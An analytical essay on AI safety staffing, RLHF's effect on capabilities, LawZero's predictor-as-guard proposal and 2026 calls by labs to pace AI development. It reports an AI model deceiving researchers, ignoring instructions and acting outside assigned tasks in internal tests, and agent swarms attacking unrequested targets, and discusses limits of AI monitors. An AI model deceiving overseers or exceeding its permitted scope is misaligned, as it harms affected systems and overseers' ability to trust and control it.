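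Capabilities research seems to be growing faster than technical safety research. The analysis puts growth in technical safety staff at 21% a year, while a reader's rough estimate for capabilities staff is 30–40%, based partly on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000. If safety staff grow by 21% a year and capabilities staff by 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers halves roughly every six years.

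Nobody has a comparable count of capabilities researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026, but most of these jobs involve ordinary products. The labs publish little about how they divide their staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) calls their investment in safety roles a "rounding error" next to what they spend on making models more powerful. In 2023 OpenAI promised its team on controlling superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but dissolved the team the following year after both leaders resigned.

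### Where fellows go to work

Most newcomers enter through fellowships, which pay them to do a few months of research under an experienced mentor. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded a safety organisation. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the first figure at 78% and adds that more than 40% of fellows in Anthropic's programme got full-time jobs.

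These figures don't identify the employers. Someone who studies deception at a university and someone who makes Claude follow instructions can both count as working in safety. MATS is also unusually prestigious, so its graduates probably find safety jobs more easily than others do.

Fellowships may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the number who worked in AI safety in 2025. Some people take more than one fellowship, and new funding will create jobs, but the field can hardly absorb that many beginners, and it is particularly short of senior researchers to supervise them. Those who don't find safety jobs will have learned how to train and test large models, skills that AI companies pay for. There are no good data on how many of them go on to capabilities research.

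### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best test of whether safety research speeds AI up. People compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score *r*, such that the predicted probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

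Paul Christiano started writing about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on it. That year he and his co-authors, who included Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements, without having to write a formula for a good backflip. Christiano saw this as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people could not easily judge, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

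Training on human feedback also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, trained with the same method, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

Christiano defended his work that month in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't properly study the hard problems of alignment until they have built the basic solution and seen where it fails. He also thought the method mattered less to business than it appeared, because training a model to imitate good conversations works nearly as well. He believed ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He argued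 that people would soon have found out anyway, and that a sudden discovery later might have been worse because more money and computing power would have been ready to pour in at once.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, replied that training with human feedback had removed a major obstacle to selling chatbots. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and he doubted that imitation alone would have fixed this. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. A few weeks later he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and had insulted and threatened its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had released it without training it on human feedback. If they were right, the imitation that Christiano thought nearly as good had produced a chatbot no company could sell. But another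 reader noted that people liked Character.AI's chatbots, which seemed to depend largely on imitation.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they seemed to. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano accepted that and estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought each of these extra dollars would speed up AGI perhaps three to five times as much as an average dollar spent on AI, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to somewhere between three and ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, which estimates in weeks don't capture.

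Another critic argued that if companies would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something earlier and differently matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer is right but incomplete, because he still has to show what safety gained from the head start. The most useful gain may be knowledge of how the method fails, for instance by making a model more convincing but no more accurate.

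### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build AI that has no goals of its own. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By February 2026 it was planning to grow to more than 200 people, according to Canada's AI minister (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). On 16 September Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding (LawZero, 2026). Bengio's October letter urged safety-minded researchers to leave frontier labs. It cited this funding as "more than $200 million" and mentioned a plan to secure billions more. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and large-scale computing, part of it in Canada. *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio* (Fortin, 2026) names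 the Canadian firms Hypertec and 5C as partners.

LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true given everything in its training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever text it sees, including lies. LawZero wants to label the training text with its context, so that the predictor can distinguish whether someone made a claim from whether the claim is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper from LawZero and several universities, argues that such a system could predict what a scheming agent would do without scheming itself, because its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

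One use would be to guard other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it exceeded a limit. Choosing the limit is difficult. If the guard allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, an agent that takes a million independent actions just under the limit still has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

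*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection by proving, under assumptions from cryptography, that a filter weaker than the model it protects can't reliably catch every harmful prompt. Bengio's team accepts that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. But a company with a trustworthy AI that intelligent would have less reason to use the untrusted one. It would probably still do so because customers want AI that carries out tasks, which a predictor doesn't do.

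Someone could make it do so, however. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. They would rely on technical safeguards, security and law to prevent this. If LawZero succeeds, it will have built a very capable system that needs guarding from thieves, and its research could help companies that want agents, much as Christiano's research did.

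### Away from advanced AI or into it

Suppose fear brings 100 people into safety research, 30 of whom would otherwise have worked on capabilities. Ten of the 100 later switch to capabilities anyway, and a tenth of the work the other 90 do also makes AI more capable. Capabilities research loses 30 people and gains the equivalent of 19. If three-tenths of that safety work makes AI more capable, capabilities research gains the equivalent of 37, and the fear has sped up AI development. No survey has measured any of these numbers. The share of safety work that also advances capabilities is probably largest in the labs' own safety teams, including those at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

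There are too few safety researchers for their choice of field to change the pace of AI development much. If all 600 technical safety researchers had gone into capabilities instead, they would have increased OpenAI's staff by a fifth, and the whole industry's by far less. A single useful method can have a larger effect, because every company can copy it. Christiano guessed that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

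## Attempts to slow down together

If one lab stops developing advanced AI, its customers and researchers can move to labs that continue, and the technology arrives at nearly the same time. Since 2023, people who fear superintelligence have therefore asked all the labs to slow down at once. By autumn 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI each also held back a model, but forecasters think Anthropic's six-week delay postponed dangerous AI by only two or three days.

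### Why one lab's restraint depends on the others

The basic reason to slow down is that safety research takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this will still be true when AI systems do most of the research, because the time they have before the next, more capable generation arrives will matter.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose a lab with one rival values the four possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

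| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Lab races | 4 | 2 |

The lab gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

Enough fear changes these values. A lab that expects superintelligence to kill everyone should prefer a joint slowdown (now worth 4) to racing ahead alone (now worth 3). If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. Such a lab would slow down without being forced if it had good evidence that its rival would probably do the same.

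Evidence that rivals will keep an agreement to slow down is harder to get when there are many of them. If a lab has five rivals, each independently 80% likely to keep the agreement, the chance that all five do is 33%. Labs that fear superintelligence could all want a slowdown and still race because they do not trust one another.

### Three open letters, 2023 to 2025

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

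No frontier lab announced a pause. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so his statement is poor evidence that the letter changed his plans.

Dario Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to monitor large training runs. In 2026, AI researchers were still complaining that nobody had the tools to do so.

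In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who headed competing labs. The lab heads could all agree to it partly because it didn't call for any specific action.

Governments did more in response to the alarm of 2023 than companies did, though the statement was only one cause, since ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention to AI. That November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded what is now the AI Security Institute. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to set its own limit on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit.

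The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went furthest. It asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted by Scher and colleagues). It was the only one of the three letters to make the public's consent a condition for going ahead. Its signatories included people who agree on little else, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The labs carried on, but Sanders and Casar proposed a similar ban in Congress eleven months later.

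### *Pacing the Frontier*

In 2026, pressure to slow down began to come from inside the labs. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. A week later, employees of several labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

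On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, all of them from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter was not simply staff putting pressure on their bosses.

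Employees of several AI companies wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as being able to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

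In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, using a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing AI. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Somebody can support pacing and still want AI to improve faster than it did in 2025.

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The third does not follow from the other two, because a bad mechanism for slowing down could make things worse. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, gave the same warning in a comment published with his signature, and said pacing would work only if countries did it together.

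OpenAI officially supported the letter. Its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, accepted that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

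### Amodei's call in September

By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it made models more capable, and gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm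 could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three parts:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
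- The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including ways of verifying them.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly posted that they agreed a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Their posts committed them to little, because none of the three said how much slower their own company would go.

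Sanders and Casar's bill, announced nine days earlier, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither the president nor Congress was in a hurry to act on either proposal.

### Objections from Washington and the courts

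David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objected that developers were responsible for making their own technology safe and that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). That is hard to reconcile with what Coxon gave up, including all his Anthropic equity.

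Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because big companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

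Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the other objection, that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This objection is stronger against a long American pause than against a delay of a few weeks. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's supply of advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

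At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later pointed out that the accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord could make the labs more careful without slowing them down.

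Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree with their competitors to produce less can break American antitrust law even if their motives are good. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

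Whatever its merits, the suit makes it riskier for labs to give one another the assurances that a voluntary slowdown would need. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

Critics of the labs say the companies' lobbying contradicts their warnings. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Politicians were also getting tired of the executives. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October AI leaders were becoming a political liability.

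### The November plan

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to submit models to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a dangerous release or training run. Companies would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

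Recursive self-improvement has no obvious threshold. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data. A model might one day build its successor with no human involvement. The waiting period sets a limit without requiring anyone to decide where between these two points the danger starts.

Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

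Critics who share Amodei's fear thought this was far too little. In September the mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the labs to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to a passenger who suggested slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the passenger's suggestion to 85. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach dangerous capabilities, waiting 14 days after each would add at most 12 weeks.

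Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will prompt its rivals to improve theirs. Mowshowitz objects that a company that stays in front also makes its rivals hurry, and that it could set the same example from second place.

According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, Congress may become more willing to act in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Trump could still veto a bill.

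### Public fear as a reason

People rarely cited public fear as a reason for these measures. Amodei cited faster progress and the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI cited test results when it shelved a model in September, and Anthropic cited security and alignment for its six-week delay. *Pacing the Frontier* raised concerns about the automation of AI research. Amodei's September essay mentions public opinion mainly to say that one benefit of slowing down is more time for society to discuss how to use AI.

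The order of events supports these explanations. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, OpenAI paused some of its work after the break-in disclosed in July, and the employees' letter came out that month. All of this happened before the alarm in September.

Staff had a clearer influence. Amodei took his central phrase from the employees' letter, though he had signed it himself. He also says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may mention the practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. This kind of pressure depends on what researchers want, and most of the public will never be offered a job at a frontier lab.

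Executives may not give their full reasons. A chief executive would rather appear to follow engineering judgement than an opinion poll, and public alarm makes it more embarrassing to release a model that misbehaves. The public's influence is easiest to see in politics, because Sanders and Casar need votes and most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to slow down.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October as a big improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried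 to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a product it had nearly finished. The decision also shows that a lab can stop a release because of its own tests, without any law or treaty. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a better model. A company can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research, and that use could lead to recursive self-improvement. A waiting period like Amodei's would restrict internal research, while cancelling a launch does not.

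### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
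| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later; automation of nearly all office work about 3.5–5 months later |

Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. The last estimate is generous because it assumes the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

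The six-week delay achieves so little because it postpones only the training run, and researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after six weeks a lab needs about 12% less computing to reach the same result. A training run that would have taken 100 days takes 88, so the lab recovers 12 of the 42 days it lost. If efficiency improves ninefold a year, it recovers 22. The lab can also run experiments on the idle chips and keep using its existing models for research.

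Competition can reduce the effect further. If a lab delays its next model, the world's most advanced model is delayed by the length of that delay or by the lab's lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. A lab with a ten-day lead that waits six weeks delays the frontier by ten days. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on Epoch's index in late 2026, so neither company could delay the frontier much by stopping alone.

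Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei was describing the delay's disadvantage to Anthropic and Lifland was describing its benefit to everyone else. Investors evidently did not mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh's newsletter.

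A waiting period works better because it delays every round of the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Its relative effect also grows as progress speeds up. A 14-day wait adds 16% to the time for a new generation if that generation takes 90 days, but 50% if it takes 28.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project think making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. They therefore favor pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, they would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

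### Biologists who held back

Scientists have slowed down together before. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

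The moratorium was short, and there was an agreed way to end it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and decided that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and the most dangerous ones ruled out for the time being. The US government issued guidelines the following year.

The public became afraid after the scientists did. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for a new laboratory at Harvard, halted the riskier experiments in the city. A panel of residents studied the question, and in February 1977 the council let the work resume under local safety rules. Public fear had stopped the riskier experiments in one city for about seven months, and that city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

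Restraint over heritable gene editing has lasted longer but been less complete. Editing an embryo changes the DNA of the resulting child and of that child's descendants. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. About 70 countries prohibit the practice, and nobody else is known to have done it.

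Mirror life is the closest parallel to superintelligence, because nobody has made it yet. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create them and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Some of the scientists, including the biochemist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so they gave up the goal before anybody's job or profits depended on it.

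### The physicists who stayed

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, went very differently. Many of its scientists, including Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, Rotblat left. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

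In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Joseph Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan and planned to worry about its use afterwards. Others feared for their careers. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. President Truman apparently never saw it.

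The physicists had joined because of one particular rival, but the work continued after that rival was gone. A lab founded to beat a careless competitor could likewise carry on after the competitor dropped out, because its staff would still be curious and want to keep their jobs.

### What made restraint possible

| Case | Who had to hold back | Money at stake | How easily others could check | Where to stop |
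|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field of mostly public laboratories | Little until 1976 | Fairly easily, through grants and publications | Before listed types of experiment |
| Heritable gene editing | Any well-equipped fertility clinic | Modest so far | With difficulty before a birth | Before starting a pregnancy |
| Mirror life | A handful of research groups | Almost none | Fairly easily, while few groups have the skills | Before making a living mirror cell |
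| Atomic bomb | Rival governments at war | About $2 billion | Hardly at all | No agreed point |
| Superintelligence | Several companies and at least two governments | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Easily for large data centres, with difficulty for research | Disputed |

Money seems to matter more than the number of actors in whether a slowdown holds. Thousands of clinics could attempt gene editing and almost none do, while the atomic bomb was built even though very few governments could have built one in 1944. The biologists who stopped in 1974 worked mainly at universities and lost some time. Genentech, the first company based on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg warned that scientists should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field. By that standard, AI researchers missed the chance to do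 so some years ago.

Restraint is also easier when there is a clear place to stop. Scientists who edit genes can study embryos for years and know exactly which step is forbidden. It is harder to draw such a line for AI, because labs improve their models a little at a time and every improvement is useful to somebody. AI's benefits also make restraint harder. Companies already rely on it for much of their work, whereas few people would lose anything if mirror bacteria were never created.

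AI is easier to restrict than gene editing in one respect, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty between the United States and China that relies on controlling these chips. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

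These limits would make it hard to cheat on a small scale. Such a chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take five years to reach 10²⁴. But better algorithms would let a developer achieve more with the same number of operations, so the treaty would also have to restrict research. Research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

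They admit that their treaty would forgo some benefits of AI, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their limit gives AI developers a definite stopping point, but companies have already passed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale.
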